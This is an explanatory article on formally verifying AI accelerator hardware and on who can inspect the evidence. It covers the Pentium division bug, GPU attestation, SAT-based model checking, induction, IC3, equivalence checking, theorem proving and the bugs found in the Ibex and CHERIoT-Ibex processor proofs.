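# Formal verification of AI hardware and who can inspect the evidence

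## How a chip is designed and who has to trust it

Formal verification of hardware means proving mathematically that a model of a chip has a stated property in every case the model allows. Engineers can also test a design by running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs, but a proof covers the inputs they didn't try as well, as long as the model is accurate and the property is the one people care about.

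AI systems run mostly on accelerators, chips specialized for the arithmetic used to train and run neural networks, which is largely multiplication of big matrices. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues) lists several kinds of accelerator, including graphics processing units (GPUs) such as NVIDIA's H100, Google's tensor processing units, reprogrammable chips called FPGAs, and circuits made only for AI, such as Amazon's Trainium. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain concentrated in a few companies, with NVIDIA designing the chips, Taiwan's TSMC fabricating them, and ASML and some others making the manufacturing equipment. Nearly everyone else who depends on an accelerator relies on work they did not see. They include hospitals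 that send patient records to rented servers and governments that want to know what other governments are training.

### From specification to running chip

A design starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the chip must do and must never do. At this stage the designer also picks ready-made blocks to license from outside suppliers, such as a processor core or a memory controller. Eleven third parties were involved in the design of Apple's A15 phone chip, according to *SynFuzz* (2025), a paper on bugs in chip-design software.

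Engineers then write the RTL (register-transfer level), which is the chip's source code. It lists the registers, which are small memories that hold a value from one clock tick to the next, and gives the rule for changing each one. For example, a counter might return to zero if the reset wire is on and otherwise go up by one. Some teams write in a language closer to ordinary software, such as C, and let a program generate the RTL. *Formal Security Verification of Hardware* (Kunz, Stoffel and colleagues, 2023) explains that either way the RTL is the reference model: engineers do their sign-off checks on it before manufacture, and all later versions of the design derive from it. Most formal proofs about hardware are about the RTL or something more abstract.

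Software does most of the remaining design work. A synthesis tool translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them, using a library of standard cells with known delay and power consumption. An equivalence-checking tool compares the netlist with the RTL. Other tools add circuitry for testing the finished chip, decide where each gate sits, route the wires and calculate whether signals will arrive in time. The result is the layout, a geometric drawing of transistors and wires, which the designer sends to a foundry such as TSMC for manufacturing.

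The silicon needs firmware, the low-level software that runs on small control processors inside the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) found that when an H100 starts up, the driver on the host machine supplies firmware images digitally signed by NVIDIA. New firmware versions usually come with new drivers, so a chip's behavior can change long after it leaves the factory. Finally, the cloud operator puts the chip in a server, configures it and rents it out.

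Tool vendors also belong on this list. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, studied what an attacker could do to a chip by tampering only with the design tools and the software libraries inside them. Their taxonomy yields 717 possible attacks, of which they rate 60 as highly feasible. These are combinations in a classification scheme, not incidents, but the team implemented three of them on a design flow built from open-source tools. Commercial tools share some of this exposure. Cadence, a large vendor, acknowledged in its 2024 annual report that open-source code in its products may introduce vulnerabilities. A tampered synthesis tool can add logic that no engineer wrote. The equivalence check should catch the added logic unless the attacker has also tampered with the equivalence checker.

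### Why testing cannot cover a chip

A circuit with no memory that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible input pairs, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need roughly 10^22 years to test them all. What an accelerator does next also depends on the contents of its registers, and every added bit of memory doubles the number of conceivable states. So engineers test a sample, partly random and partly aimed at the cases they expect to be hard.

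The best-known example of a chip fault missed before release is the division bug in Intel's Pentium, released in 1993. The Pentium divided in base 4, producing one quotient digit per step, by a method called SRT that allows the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Each step chooses a digit q and replaces p, what remains of the dividend, with 4(p − qd), where d is the divisor. The method works as long as q is within 2/3 of p/d, because the new ratio then falls between −8/3 and 8/3, and every ratio in that range has a suitable next digit.

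Since q need not be exact, the chip could look it up in a table of 2,048 cells, using only the leading bits of p and d. The designers put 0 in the cells they thought the algorithm would never reach, but five of those cells were reachable and should have held 2. When p/d is just under 8/3, a digit of 0 makes the next ratio nearly 32/3, which is far outside the range, and no later digit can correct the error.

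Those five entries were probably missing because of a misplaced boundary in the table. For speed, the chip stored p as two numbers that had not yet been added together, and for the lookup it added only their leading bits. The sum could be one cell, or 1/8, too low, so the designers had to move some of the boundaries between regions of the table down by 1/8. The topmost boundary should have stayed where it was. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, suspected that Intel had lowered it with the rest, although Intel blamed a script that had dropped entries while copying the table. The strongest evidence for Pratt's explanation comes from *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructed the table from its transistors under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in exactly the pattern that a misplaced boundary would leave.

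Intel's testers noticed the fault in May 1994, after the chip had gone on sale, and the company quietly corrected the design. That October Thomas Nicely, a mathematician working on twin primes, found that three Pentiums gave the wrong answer for 1/824633702441, and he went public. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on December 12, and a week later Intel gave in and agreed to replace every flawed chip, at a cost of $475 million. Programmers could avoid the fault by rescaling risky divisions, but no update could fix the chips.

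How much the bug mattered depends on the numbers being divided. About one division in nine billion goes wrong on random inputs. Intel estimated that a typical user would meet an error once in 27,000 years, while IBM's analysis suggested one every few days. Real data are not random, though. Edelman (1997) gave a new proof that the divisors at risk all have six consecutive ones in bit positions 5 through 10, and Pratt found that dividing small whole numbers, each reduced by one millionth, gave a relative error of at least one in a million about once every 400 divisions. *Intel's $475 million error* mostly accepts Intel's view of the practical harm, since Nicely seems to have been the only person to notice the bug in actual use. Even so, a failure rate measured on random inputs depends on those inputs as much as on the chip.

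Deliberate tests have a different weakness, which Pratt thought the bug exposed. Testers try to exercise every part of a design, but nobody writes a test for a table cell that everybody believes to be unreachable. Pratt was no kinder to proofs on paper: someone who has checked an algorithm by hand feels reassured, and sees little reason to have a machine check it. (Robert Colwell, architect of the later Pentium Pro, has told a story in which engineers shrank the table on the strength of a faulty proof. It probably isn't true. In that story the Pentium inherited its table from the earlier 486, which had none.)

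### What people want proved about AI hardware

The oldest requirement for a chip is that it computes correctly. People also require AI hardware to keep model weights and user data isolated and to report its own use truthfully.

Isolation matters because so much AI runs on other people's machines. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that, without special protection, a user's prompts, the model's answers and the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) sit in the server's memory in a form that the operator's software or a person with physical access can read. Confidential computing is hardware isolation meant to keep code and data hidden even from the owner of the machine. On the servers that Asad and Grunseid measured, the central processor encrypts a customer's memory with keys that the operator's software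 never holds, and encryption also covers the links from processor to GPU and between GPUs. This protection now reduces throughput by only about 1 to 3% for a well-configured language model, though by 10 to 13% for training on eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid assume, without testing it, that the isolation holds against an attacker.

Truthful reporting by chips is so far mostly a proposal. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that would support verifiable reports of how much computation a training run used, which chips it connected and where they were. A company could then show that its accelerators had not ended up in a country under export controls. But whoever holds the chip may have a motive to falsify the report, and can spend as long as they like trying.

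Isolation and truthful reporting both depend on a root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its secret keys and decides which firmware may start. Kunz and colleagues warn that a flaw there can affect virtually every application on the system, and hardware is difficult or impossible to patch. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, uses the term for components that somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for because the device generates no evidence about them. Each layer of a machine can measure the layer that starts after it, but nothing measures the first layer.

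Attestation, which builds on that bottom layer, is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. Gu and colleagues traced how an H100 produces one. During manufacture, each GPU receives a unique secret key in fuses on the silicon, along with a certificate from NVIDIA. At start-up, boot code that no one can alter loads and authenticates the next piece of firmware, and the GPU combines its secret key with measurements of that firmware to derive a signing key. When a customer's software requests a report, the GPU signs one with 64 records, each containing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The customer's software then follows the certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks with an NVIDIA service that none has been withdrawn, and compares the hashes with a list of expected values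 downloaded from NVIDIA.

If everything matches, the customer knows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA approved, but not whether the GPU's design is correct. If every H100 had missing entries in its division table, as the Pentium did, they would all still pass, because the firmware would be genuine and the hashes would match. This system does have design weaknesses. Gu and colleagues found that on an H100 in confidential mode, much of the bookkeeping data accompanying commands between processor and GPU traveled unencrypted, so a hostile operator could follow the calls and perhaps reorder or repeat them.

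### Four questions behind the word "verified"

A formal proof can establish properties of a chip's design, which attestation cannot, but it also has gaps. Cohn described them in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* after working on the proofs for Viper, a microprocessor that Britain's Ministry of Defence developed for safety-critical uses and that was by then on the market as a verified chip. A proof relates two descriptions, so it cannot establish anything about the architect's intention or about the physical chip, which can only be observed and measured. Cohn's project found errors in two of Viper's descriptions that did not appear in the chips, apparently because the manufacturer had worked from different documents.

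This skepticism can go too far. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, the computer scientist Paulson (2025) supports Cohn's complaint about exaggerated claims but rejects the philosopher James Fetzer's view that properties proved of a program in the abstract carry no guarantee for the program on a real machine. He thinks this argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. Physics also consists of mathematics about models, and people learn a good deal about real objects from it.

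The word "verified" covers three questions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The first is whether the property is true of the model, a mathematical question that software can often settle. The second is whether it is the right property. Viper's top-level specification left out what happens when an operator resets the machine, so no proof against that specification could show that resetting works. The third is whether the physical chip has the property. That depends on the synthesis tool, the foundry and the firmware, and on nobody having inserted a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the design or its manufacture.

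To confirm each answer, the designer has the specification, the RTL and the tool records. Anyone else who wants to confirm a claim is a checker, and checkers differ widely in what they can see and whom they believe. They include a buyer, an evaluation laboratory working under a confidentiality agreement, a regulator, the public, and a rival state that may distrust all of these. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to piece together NVIDIA's system from patents, driver code and intercepted messages, since most of the firmware is closed. When they scanned the H100's control registers with confidential mode on, 1,042 fields still returned values to the host. They could not work out what most of these fields were for, because NVIDIA does not publish the specification.

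## How a property of a circuit is proved

To decide whether a design has a property, software needs both in mathematical form. For a digital circuit, that form is a state machine. A state is one possible combination of values in all the registers, and the initial states are those the circuit can be in immediately after a reset. The transition relation contains every pair of states in which the second can follow the first after one clock tick. Because the signals from outside are not known in advance, the relation normally allows every combination of inputs at every tick.

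The simplest properties are safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. To prove one, an engineer has to show that no sequence of inputs leads from an initial state to a bad state. This is difficult because a circuit can have so many states. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of an n-bit counter, which has 2^n states. The earliest model checkers, programs that prove or refute such properties automatically, visited states one at a time and could handle only a few million.

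### A lock that fails for one cycle

Suppose a chip has a debug port that lets engineers read its memory during development, and a lock that should shut the port permanently. One register, L, holds 1 when the chip is locked. Another, D, holds 1 when the port is open. Both start at 0. The circuit has two input wires: set_lock, and req, which requests debug access. A prime marks a register's value after the next tick.

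L' = L or set_lock

D' = (D or req) and not L

A locked chip stays locked, and the port opens on request unless the chip is locked. The lock bit L is 1 when the chip is locked, and the port bit D is 1 when the port is open. The property is that L and D are never both 1.

The property is false, even though the rules look sensible. If set_lock and req arrive together in the first cycle, L becomes 1, and D also becomes 1 because its rule uses the old value of L, which is still 0. One tick after reset, the chip is locked with its port open. The port closes at the next tick, so the fault lasts one cycle. A test that locks the chip before requesting access will never show it.

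Replacing L by L' in the rule for D repairs the design:

D' = (D or req) and not L'

Now D' can be 1 only when L' is 0. This holds for every current state and input, so no tick can produce the bad combination, and the reset state does not have it either. That is a complete formal proof, and it covers runs of any length. In a design with thousands of registers, nobody can see such an argument at a glance, so software has to search for it.

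### From circuit to formula

To find the fault in the original rules, a tool gives every bit its own variable at every moment. L0 and D0 are the registers at reset, set0 and req0 the inputs in the first cycle, and L1 and D1 the registers one tick later. The question is whether all of the following can be true at once:

- not L0, and not D0 (the reset state)
- L1 = L0 or set0 (one tick of the lock)
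- D1 = (D0 or req0) and not L0 (one tick of the port)
- L1 and D1 (the violation)

This is an instance of Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of finding 0s and 1s for the variables that make a whole formula true. A SAT solver can solve this formula by deduction alone. L0 is 0 and L1 must be 1, so set0 must be 1. D0 is 0 and D1 must be 1, so req0 must be 1. The result is a counterexample, a concrete run that breaks the property. *Open-Source Formal Verification for Chisel*, by Laeufer, Bachrach and Sen, describes a tool for the hardware language Chisel that replays such runs on an ordinary simulator, so the engineer can look at the failing signals tick by tick. With the repaired rule, the formula has no solution, since D1 could be 1 only if L1 were 0.

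Solvers expect the formula as a list of clauses, all of which must hold. Each clause is a string of variables or negated variables joined by "or". An AND gate with inputs a and b and output c turns into three clauses:

(a or not c), (b or not c), (not a or not b or c)

The two short clauses allow c to be 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the long clause forces c to be 1 when they are. This method, named after the logician Grigori Tseitin, gives each gate its own variable, which keeps the formula about as large as the circuit. Multiplying everything out into clauses without the extra variables can make the formula exponentially larger.

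When deduction stalls, the solver picks a variable, tries a value and follows the consequences. Take the clauses (not x or y) and (not x or not y). Trying x = 1 forces y to be both 1 and 0, so x must be 0. If n other variables are still unassigned, this conflict rules out 2^n assignments. Modern solvers also identify which earlier choices caused a conflict and add a clause that forbids that combination, so they don't try it again. According to Biere and colleagues, solvers could handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables and millions of clauses by 2003. But no known method is fast on every formula, and some quite small circuits remain very hard.

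### Searching a limited number of steps

Most faults take more than one tick to appear. To look for a violation within k ticks, a tool chains together k copies of the transition relation, starting from an initial state, and requires at least one of the k + 1 states to be bad. Any solution the solver finds is a failing run. If there is none, the tool raises k and tries again. *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 1999) introduced this method, called bounded model checking. Because the search starts with short runs, it finds the shortest counterexample, which is usually the easiest to understand.

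The older approach collected all reachable states by adding those reachable in one more tick until no new ones appeared. It stored the set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compact graph of a Boolean function. This approach gives a full proof when it finishes, but the graphs can grow too large for any memory, notoriously for multipliers. The 2003 survey describes a test in which two tools compared a 16-bit multiplier that works over several cycles with one that produces its answer at once, checking one output bit at a time. On the eighth bit, the BDD tool took 29 minutes and the SAT-based tool took 7 seconds. On the ninth, the BDD tool exceeded a gigabyte of memory, while the SAT-based tool took 29 seconds and went on to complete all 16. IBM's BDD-based checker, in the better of two configurations, failed on three of 13 hardware designs with known bugs. A SAT solver called Chaff found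 the bugs in all 13, in under seven minutes each. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2024) quote a 2018 award citation that credits the SAT-based method with making model checkers a standard tool for hardware verification.

Some properties require that something good eventually happens, for instance that every request gets an answer. A finite run can refute such a property only if it returns to a state it has already visited, because otherwise the answer might still come. The 1999 paper gives the example of a three-bit shift register that should be empty after three shifts but is mistakenly fed 1s instead of 0s. Once the register holds 111, it stays that way forever, and that loop is the counterexample.

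If the search finds nothing up to k, the property holds for k ticks after reset but could still fail at tick k + 1. A safety property is fully proved once k is large enough for the circuit to have had time to reach every reachable state. For an n-bit counter, that takes 2^n − 1 ticks, so a fault that appears only when a 32-bit counter is full takes more than four billion ticks to reach. In the experiments collected in the survey, the method seldom got past about 80 ticks. Solvers have improved since, but Kunz and colleagues still described the method in 2023 as mostly a way to find bugs.

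### Induction

Induction can prove that a property holds in runs of every length without following each run. An engineer shows that every initial state has the property, and that one clock tick from any state with the property always leads to another state with it. Every state the circuit can reach therefore has the property. The solver needs only one copy of the transition relation for this proof. The repaired lock passes immediately.

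Induction fails to prove many true properties. For example, a three-bit counter starts at 0, counts up to 3, and returns to 0. From the states it never reaches, the circuit happens to add one, so 4 leads to 5, 5 to 6, 6 to 7, and 7 to 0. The property "the counter never holds 5" is true, but induction fails because state 4 satisfies the property and the next state is 5. Nothing in the property rules out state 4, so the solver reports a counterexample that starts there, even though the chip can never be in that state.

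The solution is to prove a stronger property, such as "the counter holds at most 3". This is true at the start, and every step from 0, 1, 2 or 3 leads to one of those values. It also implies the original property, since 5 is more than 3. A condition that is true at the start and preserved by every step is called an inductive invariant, and finding one is usually the hard part of the proof.

Sometimes the parts of an invariant are inductive only together. Aaron Bradley, who invented the algorithm described below, gives an example in *Understanding IC3*. Two numbers x and y start at 1, and each step replaces both with their sum. The claim that y is always at least 1 isn't inductive by itself, because if x is −1 and y is 1, the next y is 0. Adding "x is at least 0" rules out this case, but that statement isn't inductive by itself either, because y might be negative. Together they are inductive,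 because if both hold before a step, both hold after it.

Chip companies have long used a version of this approach. In interval property checking, which Siemens developed in the 1990s, the tool examines a short stretch of time, such as the few cycles in which a processor executes one instruction, starting from any state. The result therefore holds at every moment of the chip's life, but engineers have to write invariants to rule out false alarms from unreachable states. Kunz and colleagues put the pace at about 2,000 lines of RTL per engineer per month when the aim is to cover a design's entire behavior.

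Sometimes k-induction can replace the invariant. Its step assumes that the property has held for k states in a row and shows that it holds in the next one. For the counter, k = 2 is enough. To reach 5 after two good states, the counter would have to hold 4 just before and some other number before that, but no number leads to 4, since 3 goes back to 0. The first two states after reset, 0 and 1, also satisfy the property, which completes the proof.

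If the counter also has a pause input that freezes it, it can stay in state 4 for any number of steps before moving to 5, and k-induction fails for every k. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, avoid this by considering only runs that never repeat a state. The method still finds every violation, because the shortest route to a bad state never repeats a state. Given enough time, it can prove or disprove any safety property of any finite circuit. Sheeran and colleagues were somewhat surprised that most examples they had tried needed only a small k, but Bradley points out that the necessary k can also be prohibitively large.

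### Letting the tool find the invariant

IC3, which Bradley published in 2010, searches automatically for an inductive invariant and, unlike bounded model checking, does not unroll the circuit into copies for successive time steps. Een, Mishchenko and Brayton simplified it in *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability* and gave it its other name, PDR.

The algorithm keeps a series of sets of states, called frames. Frame 0 contains exactly the initial states. Frame 1 contains every state the circuit can reach within one tick, and perhaps others; frame 2 does the same for two ticks, and so on. Course slides from TU Graz (2026) list three conditions that must hold throughout: each frame lies inside the next one, no frame contains a bad state, and one tick from any state in a frame leads into the next frame. If two neighboring frames become equal, a tick from any state in that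 set leads back into the set, so it is an inductive invariant and the property is proved.

The algorithm runs quickly on the counter without the pause input. Frame 0 contains only 0, and frame 1 starts with every value except 5. The solver finds that frame 1 contains 4, from which the counter would go to 5. The counter can't get from frame 0 to 4 in one tick, since 0 leads only to 1, so the algorithm may remove 4 from frame 1.

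A real chip has too many states to remove one by one, so the algorithm looks for a larger group that can be ruled out for the same reason. In binary, 4 is 100. Dropping the last digit gives the group 4 and 5, and dropping the middle digit as well gives every number that starts with 1, which is 4 to 7. The circuit cannot reach this group in one tick from frame 0 either. The leading 1 cannot be dropped, because the group would then include the reset state. Removing the group leaves only the states whose leftmost bit is 0, which are the numbers up to 3. The algorithm then tests whether the leftmost bit is also 0 in frame 2. It is, so the two frames are equal and the proof is finished, without an engineer having had to think of the invariant.

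If 4 had been reachable from the previous frame, the algorithm would have tried to exclude the states that led to 4, then the states that led to those, and so on back toward the initial states. It either excludes them all or reaches an initial state, in which case it has found a real failing run. Een and colleagues measured that about 80% of the running time is spent shortening descriptions in the way just shown. IC3 came third in a 2010 competition, behind two mature systems that combined several methods. Een and colleagues then called it the most important advance of its kind in almost a decade, although bounded model checking was still better on average at finding bugs.

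Circuit size still limits what can be proved. Kunz and colleagues wrote that methods for full, unbounded model checking could handle a few hundred bits of state, while a single module of a modern chip typically has hundreds of thousands. Engineers therefore apply these methods to small parts of a design, or to statements that depend on only a small part.

### Comparing two circuits

Often the specification is itself a circuit. For example, a company that has checked its RTL wants to know that the netlist still does the same thing. A tool connects both versions to the same inputs, compares each pair of outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 when they differ, and joins the results with an OR gate. The combined circuit, called a miter, outputs 1 exactly when at least one pair of outputs differs. If a SAT solver shows that the miter can never output 1, the two versions are equivalent for all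 inputs. For circuits with registers, the tool usually pairs up the registers of the two versions and compares the logic that feeds each pair.

Suppose the specification is an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c, and that the synthesis tool has replaced it by a circuit that inverts both inputs and feeds them into a NOR gate with output d. A NOR gate gives 1 only when both of its inputs are 0, so d should equal c. Written as clauses, with the inverters already simplified away, the miter looks like this:

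1. a or not c
2. b or not c
3. not a or not b or c
4. a or not d
5. b or not d
6. not a or not b or d
7. c or d
8. not c or not d

Clauses 1 to 3 describe the AND gate, clauses 4 to 6 describe its replacement, and clauses 7 and 8 state that the outputs differ. A single rule, called resolution, is enough to show that these clauses cannot all be true. If one clause contains x and another contains not x, and both clauses are true, then at least one of their other terms must be true, whatever the value of x. Joining those other terms with "or" therefore gives a new clause that follows from the original two.

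| New clause | Follows from | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 and 7 | a or d |
| 10 | 4 and 9 | a |
| 11 | 2 and 7 | b or d |
| 12 | 5 and 11 | b |
| 13 | 3 and 10 | not b or c |
| 14 | 12 and 13 | c |
| 15 | 6 and 10 | not b or d |
| 16 | 12 and 15 | d |
| 17 | 8 and 14 | not d |
| 18 | 16 and 17 | (empty) |

The last clause is empty, so nothing can make it true. Clauses 1 to 8 therefore have no solution, which means the circuits are equivalent. If the outputs differed, one of them would be 1, which requires both inputs to be 1, but then both outputs are 1, so they don't differ. The refutation of a real miter can run to millions of lines, but each line is as easy to check as these, so a small program can confirm the result and nobody has to trust the solver. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) presents a way for a designer to convince a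 buyer that such a refutation exists while keeping the circuit secret.

Comparing a circuit with a copy of itself can find faults. Darbari's *Formal verification of low-power RISC-V processors* applies this method to Ibex, a small open-source processor core that was still under development. Safety-critical systems sometimes run two identical processors side by side and raise an alarm if they disagree, and Darbari wanted to prove that two copies of Ibex with the same inputs never would. The tool found eight violations. The RTL contained values marked X, for "unknown", and in silicon an X becomes a 0 or a 1, which may differ between the two copies.

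### Theorem proving

All of these methods work on one circuit of a fixed size. A SAT solver that has verified a 16-bit adder must start again for the 32-bit version. A theorem prover, such as HOL, Coq or Isabelle, is a general-purpose program for mathematics. The engineer writes definitions and statements in formal logic and directs the proof, while the program fills in routine steps and accepts only steps that follow from the rules of the logic.

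With a theorem prover one can show that an adder is correct for every width at once. The usual simple design is a row of identical cells. Each takes one bit from each number, a and b, and a carry c from the cell to its right, and produces a sum bit s and a new carry c* such that

s + 2c* = a + b + c.

Suppose that the first n cells are correct. If A and B are the numbers formed by the lowest n bits, S is the number formed by their sum bits and c is the carry that comes out, this means that

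S + 2^n c = A + B.

Now multiply the equation of the next cell by 2^n and add it to this one. The term 2^n c appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

(S + 2^n s) + 2^(n+1) c* = (A + 2^n a) + (B + 2^n b).

This is the same statement for n + 1 bits. For zero bits the statement is 0 = 0, so by induction it is true for every width.

Engineers use theorem provers when the specification is about numbers more than bits, such as a requirement that a divider return the exact quotient, correctly rounded. They also use them when a design is too large for a model checker, or when a proof has to connect several levels of description, from software down to gates. After the Pentium bug, most of this work focused on floating-point units, and Kunz and colleagues report that the larger chip makers keep teams of specialists for it. The provers can pass small subproblems to a SAT solver.

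The main drawback of theorem proving, as Kunz and colleagues saw it in 2023, is the expert labor it requires. Chips are written in languages such as Verilog, and someone first has to translate them into logic. If that translation is wrong, the theorem is about a different circuit. A proof attempt that gets stuck also does not by itself show whether the design is wrong or the engineer has missed an idea. Isabelle and some other provers come with tools that search for counterexamples. Darbari, whose company makes a product for the competing method, therefore goes too far in saying that a theorem prover never gives a counterexample when the design has a bug, leaving a person to work out why the proof fails.

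### When "proven" means little

A tool can report a correct result that is almost worthless. Suppose an engineer checking the faulty lock assumes that set_lock and req never arrive together, perhaps because the firmware is supposed to send them separately. A check of one tick after reset then passes, even though the design is broken. A check of two ticks fails, because req can open the port in the first cycle and set_lock can arrive in the second, while the rule for D is still using the old L.

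Suppose the engineer ties req to 0, since nobody plans to use the debug port during the check. D then stays at 0. "D is 0" is an inductive invariant and implies the property, so the tool can prove the property for runs of any length. A larger bound would not reveal the fault, because the assumption has removed every run in which it could appear.

Something similar happened with Ibex. Darbari had prepared a set of properties, roughly one per instruction, that compare what the processor does with what the RISC-V instruction set prescribes. An earlier core from which Ibex derives had known problems with its debug unit, so he first held the debug-request input at 0. The tool proved every instruction check, three quarters of them in about seven minutes and the slowest in 12 to 24 hours. When he let the input vary, about 57 of the properties failed, nearly all because of one mistake. If a debug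 request arrived in the same cycle that the controller was decoding an instruction, the instruction executed incorrectly. The earlier core had logic to prevent this, but Ibex lacked it. When Darbari told the tool to assume that requests never arrive in that cycle, it again fully proved the failing branch check he had traced.

So for that instruction, the same property on the same RTL was proven, refuted and proven again, depending on one line about an input pin. An outsider who received only the list of proven properties could not have noticed this. They must also see the assumptions and judge whether they will hold in practice. Darbari, for example, doubted that anyone could control when a debug request arrives. Some assumptions come from the tool rather than the engineer. The tool by Laeufer and colleagues assumes by default that the reset wire is on in the first cycle. This is reasonable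 for most users, but the proof then doesn't cover a chip that starts without a proper reset.

Assumptions can also contradict each other. If one file requires a wire to be 1 at every tick and another requires it to be 0, no run satisfies both, so the solver will find no violation of any property, even a false one.

A property may also hold vacuously, because the situation it describes never arises. Darbari's check for the "branch if equal" instruction requires that if the processor issues the instruction and the two registers are equal, the program counter holds the branch address shortly afterwards. If someone mistyped the instruction's code in the check, the "if" part might never be true, and the property would pass on a processor that cannot branch. The extreme case is a design with no properties. Laeufer and colleagues note that their example check passes regardless of changes to the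 circuit until someone adds an assertion to it.

To detect vacuity, engineers ask the tool for a run in which the "if" part occurs; if it can't produce one, the pass means nothing. This check doesn't catch a property that is too weak. For example, a chip whose debug port never opens satisfies "never L and D together", and engineers would find the fault only with another property, such as one requiring that a request on an unlocked chip opens the port. For this problem, Kunz and colleagues describe mutation analysis, in which a tool deliberately plants faults in the design and counts how many make some property fail. Stricter methods check that the properties determine the design's behavior completely, so that any two circuits satisfying all of them must be equivalent. Writing such a set takes far more work than writing "never L and D together", and engineers need to understand the design's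 internals to do it.

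## What has been proved about processors and arithmetic

Darbari checked Ibex against roughly one property per instruction, which can miss errors that occur between instructions. For example, a processor might add two numbers correctly and then corrupt a register before the next instruction starts. A later proof about the same core also rules out such errors. It shows that Ibex and a complete description of its instruction set produce the same memory requests, in the same order, for as long as the chip runs.

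Ploix, an Oxford undergraduate, started the work in the summer of 2023 on CHERIoT-Ibex, Microsoft's version of the core with extra memory protection. A year later he extended it to plain Ibex for lowRISC, the nonprofit company that maintains the core.

### A specification that is also a circuit

The description is in Sail, a language for defining instruction sets. For example, it defines the instruction that adds a constant to a register with a bit pattern and one line of arithmetic. RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V standard, chose a Sail model as its official reference in 2020. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a compiler that translates Sail into SystemVerilog, the language of Ibex's RTL, so that a model checker can load both the description and the RTL.

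The compiled specification is a circuit that stores no state. Its inputs are the contents of the registers a programmer can see, one instruction, and any data arriving from memory. Its outputs are the new register contents and the requests to memory. It executes an instruction in one step, whereas Ibex spreads the work over several clock cycles and may start the next instruction before the current one finishes. A tool therefore can't check Ibex just by comparing the two circuits' outputs at every cycle.

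The proof uses the reference circuit once per instruction, when the instruction leaves the execute stage. The circuit takes the current register contents as input, and its output travels with the instruction through the rest of the chip. Each time the instruction changes a register, the model checker compares the change with that stored output. Further properties cover the gaps between instructions by requiring the reference circuit's input for each instruction to equal its output for the previous one.

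Write s_n for the state of the chip at consultation n, abs(s_n) for the register contents a programmer would see in that state, and i_n for the inputs. Let a_n be the state of the specification when it runs on its own, so that a_(n+1) = Spec(a_n, i_n). The model checker proves that

abs(s_(n+1)) = Spec(abs(s_n), i_n).

If abs(s_n) = a_n, the right-hand side is Spec(a_n, i_n), which is a_(n+1). So if the chip and the specification agree at one consultation, they agree at the next, and by induction at all later ones. Ploix and colleagues assumed without proof that they agree at the first. The model checker also proves that the chip's memory requests between two consultations are the ones the reference circuit gives for abs(s_n). Since abs(s_n) = a_n, the two streams of requests are the same.

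The final claim covers only memory requests because abs is the engineers' own interpretation of the chip's internal signals. If that interpretation is wrong, matching registers would prove little. Requests on the core's outer pins need much less interpretation, although someone still has to define which signals on which cycles count as one request.

A chip that froze after its first instruction would pass every check described so far, because no second consultation would occur. The proof must therefore also establish liveness, the property that another consultation always follows. The tool proves an upper limit on the number of cycles for each part of an instruction's path and adds these limits together. The proof assumes that memory responds within 10 cycles and that an interrupt eventually wakes a sleeping processor.

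The argument that the model checker's results together imply the final claim was at first a proof on paper. In 2025 Ploix checked this implication in the theorem prover Lean.

### The bugs in CHERIoT-Ibex

CHERIoT-Ibex replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities, which are memory addresses stored with permissions and the bounds of the memory region they can be used to access. Software can make new capabilities only from existing ones, and only by narrowing the bounds or dropping permissions, so a program cannot give itself more access than it received. To save space, the chip stores the bounds in a shortened form that depends on the address. Changing the address can therefore move the bounds, so the chip has to check for this.

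Ploix and colleagues found around 30 bugs, nearly all in the capability extensions, and four of them let a program widen its own access. One was an overflow in the check the chip made before each load or store. The check compared the address with t − w, where t is the top of the permitted region and w is the number of bytes requested. With t = 0 and w = 4, the subtraction wrapped around to 2^32 − 4, so the chip allowed accesses outside the region.

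Another bug occurs when a program jumps to an address outside the region it may execute and an interrupt arrives before instruction memory responds. The chip raises no error until that response, and the interrupt makes it save the forbidden address in a capability without checking the bounds. The designers had left out the check because they believed an earlier stage would already have handled such an address. Intel's engineers made a similar assumption about the five empty cells in the Pentium's table. The proof exposed the capability bug because it included an invariant that every capability in the chip is well formed. That invariant was needed anyway to rule out unreachable states.

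The design was young when the work began, and Ploix and colleagues concede that simulation would have found some of these bugs. The method also found two bugs in plain Ibex, which was more mature. One was harmless. The other meant that when a program changed the memory-protection settings with one particular instruction, the chip could check the next instruction against the old settings.

### What the Ibex proof leaves out

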